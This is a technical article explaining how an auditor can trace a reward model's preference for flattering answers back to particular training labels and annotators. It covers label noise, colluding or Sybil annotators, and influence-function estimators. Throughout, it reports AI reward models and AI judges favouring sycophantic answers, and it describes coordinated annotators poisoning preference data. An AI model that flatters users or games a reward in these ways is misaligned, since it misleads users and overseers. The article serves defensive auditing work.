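# Tracing model behaviour to training examples and annotators when labels are noisy or coordinated

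## What the auditor has and what the auditor wants to know

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples, or groups of them, shape what a trained model does. Engineers use it to debug datasets. An auditor can also use it to look for the source of bad data, since an annotator (a person, an account or an AI system) supplied each label. This second use draws on separate, older research on crowdsourcing, where statisticians have worked since the 1970s on how to decide which of several annotators to believe.

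Suppose a company has trained a reward model, which scores answers so that a second model can learn to write high-scoring ones. Testers notice that it scores flattering answers higher than accurate ones. The auditor who must explain this has the training set, the final model, and the date and annotator identifier for each label. The auditor wants to know which labels made the model reward flattery, who supplied them, and whether those annotators were acting together.

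Reward models commonly favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which a user voices a mistaken belief, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models that had a question right got it wrong 11.7% to 86.9% of the time once the user suggested a wrong answer, depending on the model and the test.

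A reward model may favour flattery even if its annotators do not. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the pair, by 10.6 percentage points in one well-known dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. They also traced flattery to the grading instructions that developers give to AI judges and to the user profiles that a deployed assistant reads before it answers. A user profile cannot explain a fault in the reward model's own scores, but an AI judge can if it supplied some of the labels.

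### How a reward model learns from pairs

A training example is an input and the label the model should learn to give it, such as a photograph and the word "cat". For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two candidate answers, and the label records which answer the annotator preferred. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine how it turns an input into an output.

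The loss is a number for how badly the model does on an example. For one preference pair, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use the standard form:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

Here r is the model's score for an answer, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the model in effect gives the annotator's choice a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

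The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this many times across the dataset. In the reward model that Min and colleagues built, the gradient for a single pair had about 42 million entries, even though they were training only a small set of added parameters. A pair changes the parameters very little if the model already ranks it as the annotator did, and much more if the model ranks it the other way. Swapping the label reverses the direction of the change, so a wrong label does more harm than a missing one.

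The label doesn't record why an answer was chosen, so the model may learn whatever traits the preferred answers share. In one experiment in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the AI model Gemma chose between answers under a written set of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. With two other AI annotators, the weight was near zero or negative.

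A slight bias in the labels can have a large effect on the trained model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calculates this effect for an idealised case in which a fifth of the labels come from annotators who are 15 percentage points more likely than the rest to pick the flattering answer. On a pair that the others would split evenly, the flattering answer wins 53% of the time, and a reward model that fits this exactly scores it 0.12 higher. Training a second model against that reward multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. The size of the effect in a real system is unknown.

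### The causal question

What the auditor wants is a comparison with a model that nobody has trained. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define influence as

influence = B(counterfactual model) − B(actual model)

where the counterfactual model is the one that training would have produced from altered data, and B is the behaviour measure, a number that stands for the behaviour under audit. In the flattery case B could be the average lead of flattering answers over accurate ones on a fixed set of prompts. Training involves chance, so the definition takes an average over runs. If B falls when a label goes, that label was supporting the flattery.

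An auditor can alter a suspicious label by deleting it, changing its weight, or flipping it to what an honest annotator would have chosen. The effect of each change is a separate question. Li and colleagues computed the exact effects of deletion and of extra weight on a small image classifier. The two gave different rankings of the training examples, and the difference was not due to approximation error.

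The leave-one-out effect is the change in B when the auditor deletes one example and retrains. Measuring it for 15,000 pairs would take 15,000 training runs, so in practice auditors estimate it with an influence function, which uses gradients and the curvature of the loss. The true effect may also be close to zero, which no estimator can change. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) points out that removing one example out of billions is unlikely to change a model measurably.

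The group effect is the change in B when the auditor deletes a set of examples and retrains once. A question about an annotator is always about a group effect, because it concerns everything that annotator labelled. The single-example effects do not add up to the group effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two near-duplicates. Each looks highly influential alone, but adding both to the training set has about the same effect as adding one. Overlap also allows masking, where one bad label seems harmless because similar bad labels remain.

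The group may be small, too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 annotators made a median of 67 comparisons each. In a training set of 15,000 pairs, 67 labels would be less than 0.5% of the total.

### Ways for a label to be wrong

Label noise means wrong labels, which assumes that a right label exists. Preferences don't always have one, since one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long. The auditor therefore has to choose a standard first, such as the written guideline, and count labels that depart from it as errors.

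Random noise affects every example with the same probability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Averaging over many labels removes most noise of this sort if it is random. In another dataset, however, the less consistent annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, so careless labels can be biased in one direction.

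Class-dependent noise depends only on an example's true class. For example, image labellers produce it when they mix up two similar dog breeds. In preference data, an annotator who habitually clicks the left-hand answer would make errors mainly when the right-hand one is better. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025), robust models tolerate uniform random noise, but class-dependent noise in 20% of labels can cut test accuracy by up to about 20%.

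Content-dependent noise varies with the item itself. The usual example, which *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives, is a blurry X-ray, which a doctor is likelier to misread than a sharp one. In an experiment with 165 crowd workers, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found more disagreement on ambiguous texts. Disagreement is not the same as error, but where two annotators give different labels to a text with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. (Readers who go on to the statistical literature should know that it calls these three kinds noise "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random", so that "at random" there means class-dependent.)

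The fourth kind is shared bias, where many annotators lean the same way. Min and colleagues describe length bias, which is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality, and sycophancy bias, which is a preference for answers that agree with or flatter the user. AI annotators can share a bias too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), AI evaluators chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for humans.

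Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that annotators share, because the bias remains in the average. If their judgements are also correlated, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent annotators would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. These annotators provide about as much evidence as 48 independent people, since 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for preference annotators.

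### Collusion, innocent agreement and drift

Annotators collude when they deliberately coordinate their labels. One person can also do this alone by opening many accounts and posing as separate annotators, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) distinguishes spammers, who label at random, from colluders, who all give the same label to steer the vote. Suppose four honest annotators vote three to one for an accurate answer over a flattering one. Three spammers choosing at random between the two would overturn that result one time in eight, while three colluders voting for the flattering answer would overturn it every time.

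Annotators can also make the same mistakes without coordinating. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a dataset whose annotators could consult search engines and leading AI models. If several annotators ask the same assistant and it leans towards flattery, their errors will match. Shared instructions can also lead annotators to make the same errors. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how it trained InstructGPT, an early assistant. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. One wrong answer there could have affected the labels of everyone who read it. The researchers also tended to turn away candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

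Collusion and innocent agreement can look identical on the label sheet. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic statistical model of annotators, which assumes that each annotator errs independently of the others given the true label. Collusion and innocent agreement both violate this assumption, but they need very different remedies. If an auditor mistakes the effects of a badly written guideline for collusion, annotators may be dismissed for following instructions.

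Dataset drift is change over time in the inputs, the labelling rules, the annotators, or the model that generates the answers. If annotators are told in March to start rewarding warmth, the April labels will contradict the February ones, and both sets can be correct under the rules in force at the time. The answers also change, because a model in training starts to produce text unlike anything the first annotators saw. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden shifts in the labels around rubric updates, new model versions and vendor policy changes.

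### Measuring how well a score finds bad labels

Any detection method gives each label a suspicion score, and the auditor flags the labels above some threshold. The counts below are invented for a dataset of 15,000 pairs, about 4% of them bad. Min and colleagues planted sycophantic labels in a dataset of about that size.

| | Bad labels | Good labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 1,438 | 1,938 |
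| Not flagged | 125 | 12,937 | 13,062 |
| Total | 625 | 14,375 | 15,000 |

The method catches 80% of the bad labels (its recall) and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones (its false positive rate). Because good labels far outnumber bad ones, only 500 of the 1,938 flagged labels are bad, a precision of 26%.

AUROC and AUPRC summarise performance over all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad label has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, and guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is roughly the average precision as the auditor lowers the threshold to catch more of the bad labels, and guessing gives the share of bad labels, here about 0.04. AUROC does not depend on how rare bad labels are, so a method with a high AUROC can still be a poor basis for accusing anyone. Min and colleagues had people check 100 labels that their method had flagged in a real dataset, and the checkers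 judged 47 of them wrong. This precision of 47% is impressive if 5% of all the labels are wrong, but much less so if 40% are.

### The records an audit needs

The auditor in the opening case is lucky, because records of annotation are often incomplete. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, surveyed 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language-technology papers and found that the papers often omit how annotators were trained, how disputes were settled and how much annotators agreed. For preference data, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that timestamps are often available, annotator identifiers are less reliably available, and logs of who received which task are often missing.

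Without annotator identifiers, the auditor can still find bad labels and look for sudden changes in the labels over time or on particular topics, but cannot group labels by person or search for collusion. Some datasets omit identifiers on purpose. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a team that kept no link between annotators and responses, which also meant that annotators could not later withdraw their answers. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) recommends publishing each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously. Replacing names with codes still lets the auditor group labels, but does not show whether two codes belong to the same person.

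Without dates, the auditor cannot see drift or notice that five accounts changed their habits on the same afternoon. If the guideline version is missing, an annotator who faithfully applied the old rule looks the same as one who is ignoring the new rule. The auditor can work out the version from the dates if somebody remembers when each version took effect.

The auditor can measure an annotator's consistency only when that annotator labels the same item twice, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used preference datasets lack such repeats. Measuring agreement requires different annotators to label the same item. Neither measure can replace the other, because an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" may be perfectly consistent, and only comparison with other people over several items will reveal the difference.

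The assignment log and a record of the tool each annotator used are also worth asking for. The log matters because an annotator assigned many users seeking praise will have more flattering labels than a colleague who checked arithmetic. *VIDS* (2026), a standard for medical imaging data, sets a deliberately low minimum, requiring the annotator's name or identifier and either the date or the tool. A dataset that records only names and dates would meet this standard, but its auditor could not check whether a group of matching errors came from a shared AI assistant.

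## Computing an influence score for each training example

Good records show who supplied each label, and the influence function estimates how that label affected the model, without retraining. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation could shift an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning.

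### Deriving the formula

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z when the model has parameters θ. Training on n examples looks for the parameters θ̂ that make the average loss J as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

At the minimum, the gradient of J is zero. Rather than delete an example outright, Koh and Liang give it a small extra weight ε and track where the minimum goes. The new minimum θ̂(ε) has to satisfy

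∇J(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Now differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term changes only because the parameters move, and the matrix of second derivatives of J, the Hessian H, converts a movement of the parameters into a change of gradient. The second term leaves the gradient of the loss on z. So

H (dθ̂/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

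Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then move by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). By the chain rule, multiplying this movement by the gradient of the behaviour measure B gives the change in behaviour:

influence score of z = (1/n) ∇B(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The score estimates how much B would change if the example were removed, so a negative score means the example raises B. If B is the average amount by which the reward model scores flattering answers above others, the labels most responsible for the flattery have the most negative scores. If B is the loss on a trusted set (a small set of examples with checked labels), the most harmful labels have the most negative scores, because removing a harmful label lowers that loss.

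Many published scores have the opposite sign. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to an example, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in a footnote in *Under the Influence* that switching to removal flips the sign. Some software also drops the factor 1/n, which changes the size of the scores but not their order. Running borrowed code on one example whose effect is obvious is a good way to check the sign before trusting it.

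### Five labels by hand

Take a model with a single parameter θ, which is its prediction for every input, and train it on the labels 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. With the loss ½(θ − y)², the best θ is the mean, 0.8. Let B be the prediction itself, so its gradient is 1. For the label 0, the gradient of the loss is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The second derivative is 1 for every label, so H = 1. The influence score of the 0 is

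(1/5) × 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16

In fact, removing the 0 leaves four 1s, and the prediction rises from 0.8 to 1, a change of 0.20.

The formula underestimates the change because it approximates a curve with a straight line. With extra weight ε on the 0, the exact minimum is 0.8/(1 + ε). The slope of that curve at ε = 0 is −0.8, and the formula uses this slope all the way to ε = −1/5. The real curve gets steeper over that range because, as the 0 loses weight, the total weight of the data falls and each further reduction moves the prediction more. The formula therefore divides 0.8 by five, the original number of labels, when it should divide by the four that remain.

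For this model, the estimate for removing one label is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with 15,000 labels the error would be under 0.01%. But the error grows with the share of the data that the auditor removes, so the estimate is less accurate for removing all of a prolific annotator's labels.

With more than one parameter, H also affects which examples look harmful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for their effect on one test image of a 7. When they left H out, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful. With H included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the other training points' resistance. An example has more influence if it pulls the parameters in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrain.

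### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss is convex, so that there is one minimum to follow, that training has reached that minimum, and that H is invertible. A suitably regularised logistic regression meets these conditions. On one such model, Koh and Liang took the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects on a misclassified digit and retrained the model after removing each in turn. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones.

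A neural network's loss has many minima, and engineers usually stop training before reaching one, so the derivation's assumption of a zero gradient fails. The Hessian may also have directions of zero curvature, in which case it has no inverse, or directions of negative curvature, along which moving the parameters further lowers the loss.

The usual fix, which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) describe in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters and so never has negative curvature. Adding a small number λ, called the damping, to the curvature in every direction makes the matrix invertible. It also changes the result, most of all in directions with little curvature. With a damping of 0.1, the inverse of a curvature of 0.01 falls from 100 to about 9, while the inverse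 of a curvature of 10 barely changes.

This repair led to a dispute about what the scores mean. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared the estimates with real retraining and found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues agreed that the estimates often fail to match leave-one-out retraining in neural networks, but found that they match a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function.

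Computing this quantity exactly would require adjusting the trained model to fit example z slightly less well, while penalising changes in its predictions on the training data and in its parameters. The damped formula approximates the result. This is still useful to an auditor because it shows how the model's behaviour depends on having fitted a particular label. It does not predict the outcome of retraining from scratch, which can differ when the model would have learned the same thing from other labels.

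Both papers tested the estimators available at the time, and later work has traced part of the mismatch to inaccurate methods for computing H⁻¹.

### Estimators that use only the final model

The Hessian is far too large to store. For the 42 million trainable parameters in the reward model that Min and colleagues built, it would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ entries, which is 3.5 petabytes at two bytes each. Auditors instead compute the single vector H⁻¹∇B and take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. Computing that vector is the compute-intensive step, and it happens once per behaviour measure, however many labels there are.

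Gradient similarity is the crudest method. It replaces H with the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product of ∇B and ∇L(z), up to a constant. It requires computing one gradient per training example, but it has the same error that Koh and Liang found with the 7s.

TracIn computes the same dot product at several checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different stages of training), multiplies each by the learning rate at the time, and adds the results. A training step of size η on example z changes B by about −η ∇B·∇L(z), so the sum estimates how much all the steps on z lowered B, and therefore how much higher B would be without them. The estimate doesn't account for what later training does to those changes. Many people use only the last checkpoint, which reduces TracIn to gradient similarity.

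TRAK shrinks the problem until the matrix is small enough to invert. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, write its score as

(Pᵀ∇B)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ (Pᵀ∇L(z))

P is a random matrix that compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers while roughly preserving dot products, and Φ collects the compressed gradients of all the training examples. If P reduces each gradient from 42 million entries to 4,000, the matrix to invert has only 16 million entries. The compression loses some information, so TRAK compensates by averaging over several models or checkpoints, each of which needs its own pass over the data.

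LiSSA keeps all the parameters and finds H⁻¹∇B by repeated multiplication. It uses the series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which holds when a is between 0 and 1 and has a matrix equivalent. For a curvature of 0.5, the inverse is 2, and ten terms give 1.998. For a curvature of 0.01, the inverse is 100, but a hundred terms give only 63, and reaching 95 takes about 300. Real networks have many directions with curvature this low, called flat directions, so LiSSA can need thousands of steps. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping early has the same effect as adding extra damping. They also found that the flat directions matter a great deal for accurate scores.

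EK-FAC is fast because it assumes that each layer can be treated separately and that the layer's curvature can be approximated by combining two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. EK-FAC then measures the average squared gradient along each of the directions these matrices define and uses the results to correct the approximation. EK-FAC made it practical to use influence functions on a language model with 52 billion parameters, a use that Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*.

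More computing time makes LiSSA more accurate but doesn't reduce EK-FAC's structural error. Wang and colleagues combined the two in ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC estimate and improves it with LiSSA-style steps. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

DataInf is designed for adapters, the small sets of added parameters that engineers often train in place of a whole language model. It approximates the curvature of a layer as an average of simple matrices, one for each training example. Inverting the average is hard, but each simple matrix has an inverse with a direct formula, so DataInf averages the inverses instead. This introduces an error. For two examples with curvatures of 1 and 3, the inverse of the average is 0.5, but the average of the inverses is 0.67. The error tends to grow with the number of parameters in a layer, which is why the method suits small adapters.

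### Estimators that follow the training run

The methods so far, apart from TracIn, look only at where training ended. Unrolling methods follow the run itself and so do not need it to have reached a minimum. Let r be the change in the parameters that deleting z would cause. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a rule for updating r at each training step, which in the notation used here is

r_new = (I − ηH) r_old + (η/b) ∇L(z, θ)

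Here η is the learning rate, b is the number of examples in the batch, and H is the curvature of the loss on that batch. The last term appears only when the batch contains z, so each such batch adds to r. Every step also shrinks or stretches the r accumulated from earlier steps.

In the five-label example, suppose the prediction starts at 0 and training stops after three steps, each using all five labels with η = 0.5. The prediction goes to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. With the weight of the 0 label set to zero, it goes to 0.4, 0.64 and 0.784, so the true effect of removal is 0.084. The rule above gives 0.08, while the influence function, applied to the unfinished model, gives 0.7/5 = 0.14. With enough further training, both estimates would settle at 0.16. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove more generally that influence functions approximate unrolling after long training, under certain conditions that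 do not include convexity. Their result gives a reason to use the formula on neural networks, which Koh and Liang's derivation could not.

Following every step of a long training run takes a lot of computation, so SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients within each as constant. Each segment then needs only one calculation resembling H⁻¹∇B, for which SOURCE can use EK-FAC or ASTRA.

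*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates influence scores exactly. It fixes every source of randomness in training, then differentiates backwards through the whole run, from B to the weight of each training example. One backward pass gives the score of every example for one behaviour measure. This takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single test image and a small image classifier, it took 15 minutes on one processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC needs more compute for each additional behaviour measure, while TRAK and EK-FAC need hardly any more.

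MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, so that a slight change in an example's weight doesn't sharply change its estimated effect. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth enough and need adjusting. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

| Method | What the auditor stores | Passes over the training data | Typical model size |
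|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing extra, or compressed gradients for reuse | One | Up to billions of parameters |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | One per checkpoint | Millions to billions |
| TRAK | Projected gradients from each model | One per model, after training the models | Millions to a few billion |
| LiSSA | A few vectors as long as the parameter list | Up to thousands of batches per behaviour measure, then one pass | Millions |
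| EK-FAC | Two small matrices and a set of curvatures per layer | Two to fit, one to score | Up to tens of billions |
| DataInf | Adapter gradients | One, if the gradients are kept | Adapters on models with billions |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints, and EK-FAC matrices for each segment | As for EK-FAC, repeated for each segment | Up to about a hundred million |
| MAGIC | Training states, to replay the run | Equivalent to 3–5 training runs per behaviour measure | Up to about 2 billion, with an adapter |

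### How the estimates compare with retraining

Researchers usually judge these methods by the linear datamodeling score. They remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain without each one, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. They predict each change by adding up the influence scores of the removed examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, which is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for guessing.

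Wang and colleagues removed half the data at a time and averaged over training runs. ASTRA scored around 0.5 on many of their tasks, and often 0.6 when they averaged its estimates over several trained models. On an image classifier with convolution layers, which EK-FAC handles badly, the averaged ASTRA scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. The two methods use the same formula, so the improvement came from averaging and from computing H⁻¹∇B more accurately. This is good evidence that the formula can be useful for deep networks, although ASTRA's rankings of subsets still contain a lot of error.

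When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned with an adapter, MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because MAGIC predicts how one particular run would have turned out with its random choices held fixed, and removing only 1% of the data keeps the straight-line approximation close to the actual result.

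*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) later tested MAGIC on image classification, where it scored 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. On a language model with 92 million parameters, it scored above 0.99 in both cases. The paper also introduces SPELL, a method meant to reduce the computation needed to explain many test examples. MAGIC, which is exact, needs 500 backward passes for 500 images. SPELL uses fewer by measuring well-chosen mixtures of the images, but its score fell to 0.45 with 100 passes and 0.34 with 50.

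An auditor may be able to avoid this loss entirely. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of test examples. If the behaviour measure is the average lead of flattering answers over 500 prompts, it needs only one pass, whereas scoring each prompt separately would need 500.

There is less evidence for larger models, because retraining them hundreds of times takes too much compute. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) compared methods by retraining GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Of the methods that scale to billions of parameters, EK-FAC did best. For models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, they could check only whether their compressed scores agreed with EK-FAC's. On GPT-2, agreement with EK-FAC at the top of the ranking correlated strongly with accuracy against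 retraining (0.95 across 28 configurations), but it is unknown whether this holds at 32 billion parameters. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence that had a certain property removed, such as those containing reflexive pronouns like "himself". They then tested whether influence methods, applied to the model trained on the full corpus, picked out the removed sentences. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property. Someone therefore has to read a label with a strongly negative score, because it may have affected the reward model through something other than the flattery it seems to reward.

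Most of these tests also differ from an audit because they remove a random mix of examples, whereas an annotator's labels may all push the model in the same direction. The GPT-2 study includes a closer test, in which Heo and colleagues removed the 50 to 300 text blocks that each method ranked as most influential and retrained the model. Removing the blocks chosen by their method worsened the model's predictions more than removing those chosen by rival compression methods. However, the data were ordinary encyclopedia text, with no planted errors and no annotators.

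### Choosing a method

None of the gradient methods work if the auditor can only send prompts to the model and read its answers. An auditor who has the training data can instead train a smaller model on the same labels, check that it has the same fault, and study the smaller model. Because this model is small, the auditor can also retrain it on many random subsets of the data and fit influence scores to the results. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists this approach alongside the gradient methods. The findings apply to the smaller model, and the original may have learned something different from the same labels.

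For a linear model, or a network in which only a final linear layer was trained, the auditor can usually compute the formula without approximating H. Koh and Liang's checks suggest that the result will be close to that of real retraining if the auditor removes only a small share of the data.

MAGIC is the best choice for a small or medium-sized model when the auditor has the training code and only a few behaviour measures. Reward models often fit this description, since engineers commonly train them as adapters on a few tens of thousands of pairs. The auditor also needs the random seeds, the order of the data and a smooth training recipe. These are hard to reconstruct afterwards, so a company that expects to be audited should save them during training. If the auditor cannot reproduce the original run, they can train a new model with a suitable recipe and confirm that the fault reappears before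 computing influence scores.

If only the final weights and the data are available, ASTRA is a reasonable choice for models up to the size of GPT-2, the largest that Wang and colleagues tested. For models with billions of parameters, EK-FAC is the safer default. DataInf is quicker for adapters and may be accurate enough for choosing which labels people should read first. If several checkpoints are available and there are signs that training stopped early, SOURCE is worth the extra work.

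Storage becomes the main difficulty when the auditor wants to ask many questions of a large model. Heo and colleagues report that one uncompressed gradient takes about 13 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters, so 15,000 would fill 194 TB. Their method keeps only the signs of a few thousand well-chosen combinations of gradient values per component, which takes 58 KB per example, or under 1 GB for all 15,000. At the speed they measured, building this store would take about 25 minutes on one processor, plus the time to fit the curvature. The auditor must also keep shared files, which total 481 GB for their largest model, with 32 billion parameters.

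Computing scores from only some of the layers is another common way to save work, but it is riskier. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of scores from different parts of an image generator and found large differences, with some groups of parameters contributing very little. An auditor who uses only the last layer for convenience should check on a small model that this gives nearly the same ranking as using all the layers.

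Different methods can produce different lists of suspects. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make, even after others had failed to support it. An auditor can guard against this by writing down the method, the damping and the behaviour measure before computing any scores, and by reporting every method tried. It also helps to run a second method of a different type, such as MAGIC alongside EK-FAC, and to look closely at the labels on which they disagree.

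## Choosing the behaviour measure and the trusted examples

An influence score depends on which behaviour we measure, what change we make to the training data, and how the model trains after the change. Two scores can therefore disagree even if both are exactly correct. Li and colleagues found such disagreements when they compared deleting examples with giving them extra weight, when they changed the behaviour measure, and when they changed the training.

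The common methods differ mainly in the training they assume. Gradient similarity assumes one extra training step, an influence function assumes re-optimisation to a new minimum, and leave-one-out retraining assumes training from scratch. Most engineers measure the behaviour by default as the loss on some test examples.

### Exact scores that disagree

Li and colleagues first compared rankings on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes. They used a linear classifier whose loss has a single minimum, so they could compute each effect exactly or almost exactly. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

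They began with the behaviour measure, trying the target logit and the hard margin as well as the loss. The target logit is the classifier's raw score for the correct class, before it converts scores into probabilities. The hard margin is the target logit minus the highest score of any other class. The ranking by loss had a τ of 0.75 with the ranking by hard margin but only 0.41 with the ranking by target logit. For 43% of the training examples, the loss and the target logit gave opposite results on whether the example helped or harmed.

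The change to the data mattered less here. The ranking for deleting an example had a τ of 0.98 with the ranking for adding a tiny amount of weight to it, and 0.77 when the added weight was much larger. The assumed training mattered most, since one training step and five steps gave similar rankings (0.96), but one step and full re-optimisation gave almost unrelated ones (0.04). An auditor can usefully check one method against another only if both estimate the same quantity, so a difference between the lists from gradient similarity and an influence function is little evidence about the accuracy of either.

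Li and colleagues also tried the soft margin, which compares the correct class with all the others combined. It gave exactly the same ranking as the loss, because for a single test example the loss always falls when the margin rises. The rankings can differ when each measure is averaged over many trusted examples, because the loss gives more weight to the examples that the model gets wrong.

### Finding wrong labels with different measures

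To see which measure works best, Li and colleagues took 45,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, and randomly gave 20% of them wrong labels. They trained an image classifier on these photographs and scored each one against a trusted set of 5,000 correctly labelled photographs, 500 per class. For each measure, they then removed the 10% of training images ranked most harmful, retrained the classifier, and recorded the change in test accuracy.

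| Method | Behaviour measure | AUPRC | Wrong labels among the top 10% | Accuracy change after removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss | 0.401 | 51% | +0.6 |
| Gradient similarity | Target logit | 0.345 | 39% | −0.4 |
| Gradient similarity | Hard margin | 0.402 | 51% | +0.2 |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | 54% | +1.1 |
| TracIn | Target logit | 0.602 | 83% | +3.2 |
| TracIn | Hard margin | 0.468 | 70% | +2.2 |
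| LiSSA | Loss | 0.535 | 65% | +1.4 |
| LiSSA | Target logit | 0.421 | 49% | +0.1 |
| LiSSA | Hard margin | 0.587 | 78% | +2.2 |
| Random choice | None | 0.198 | 20% | −1.7 |

Switching from loss to target logit made TracIn much better and LiSSA worse. TracIn with the logit beat every version of LiSSA, but a test using only the loss would have clearly favoured LiSSA.

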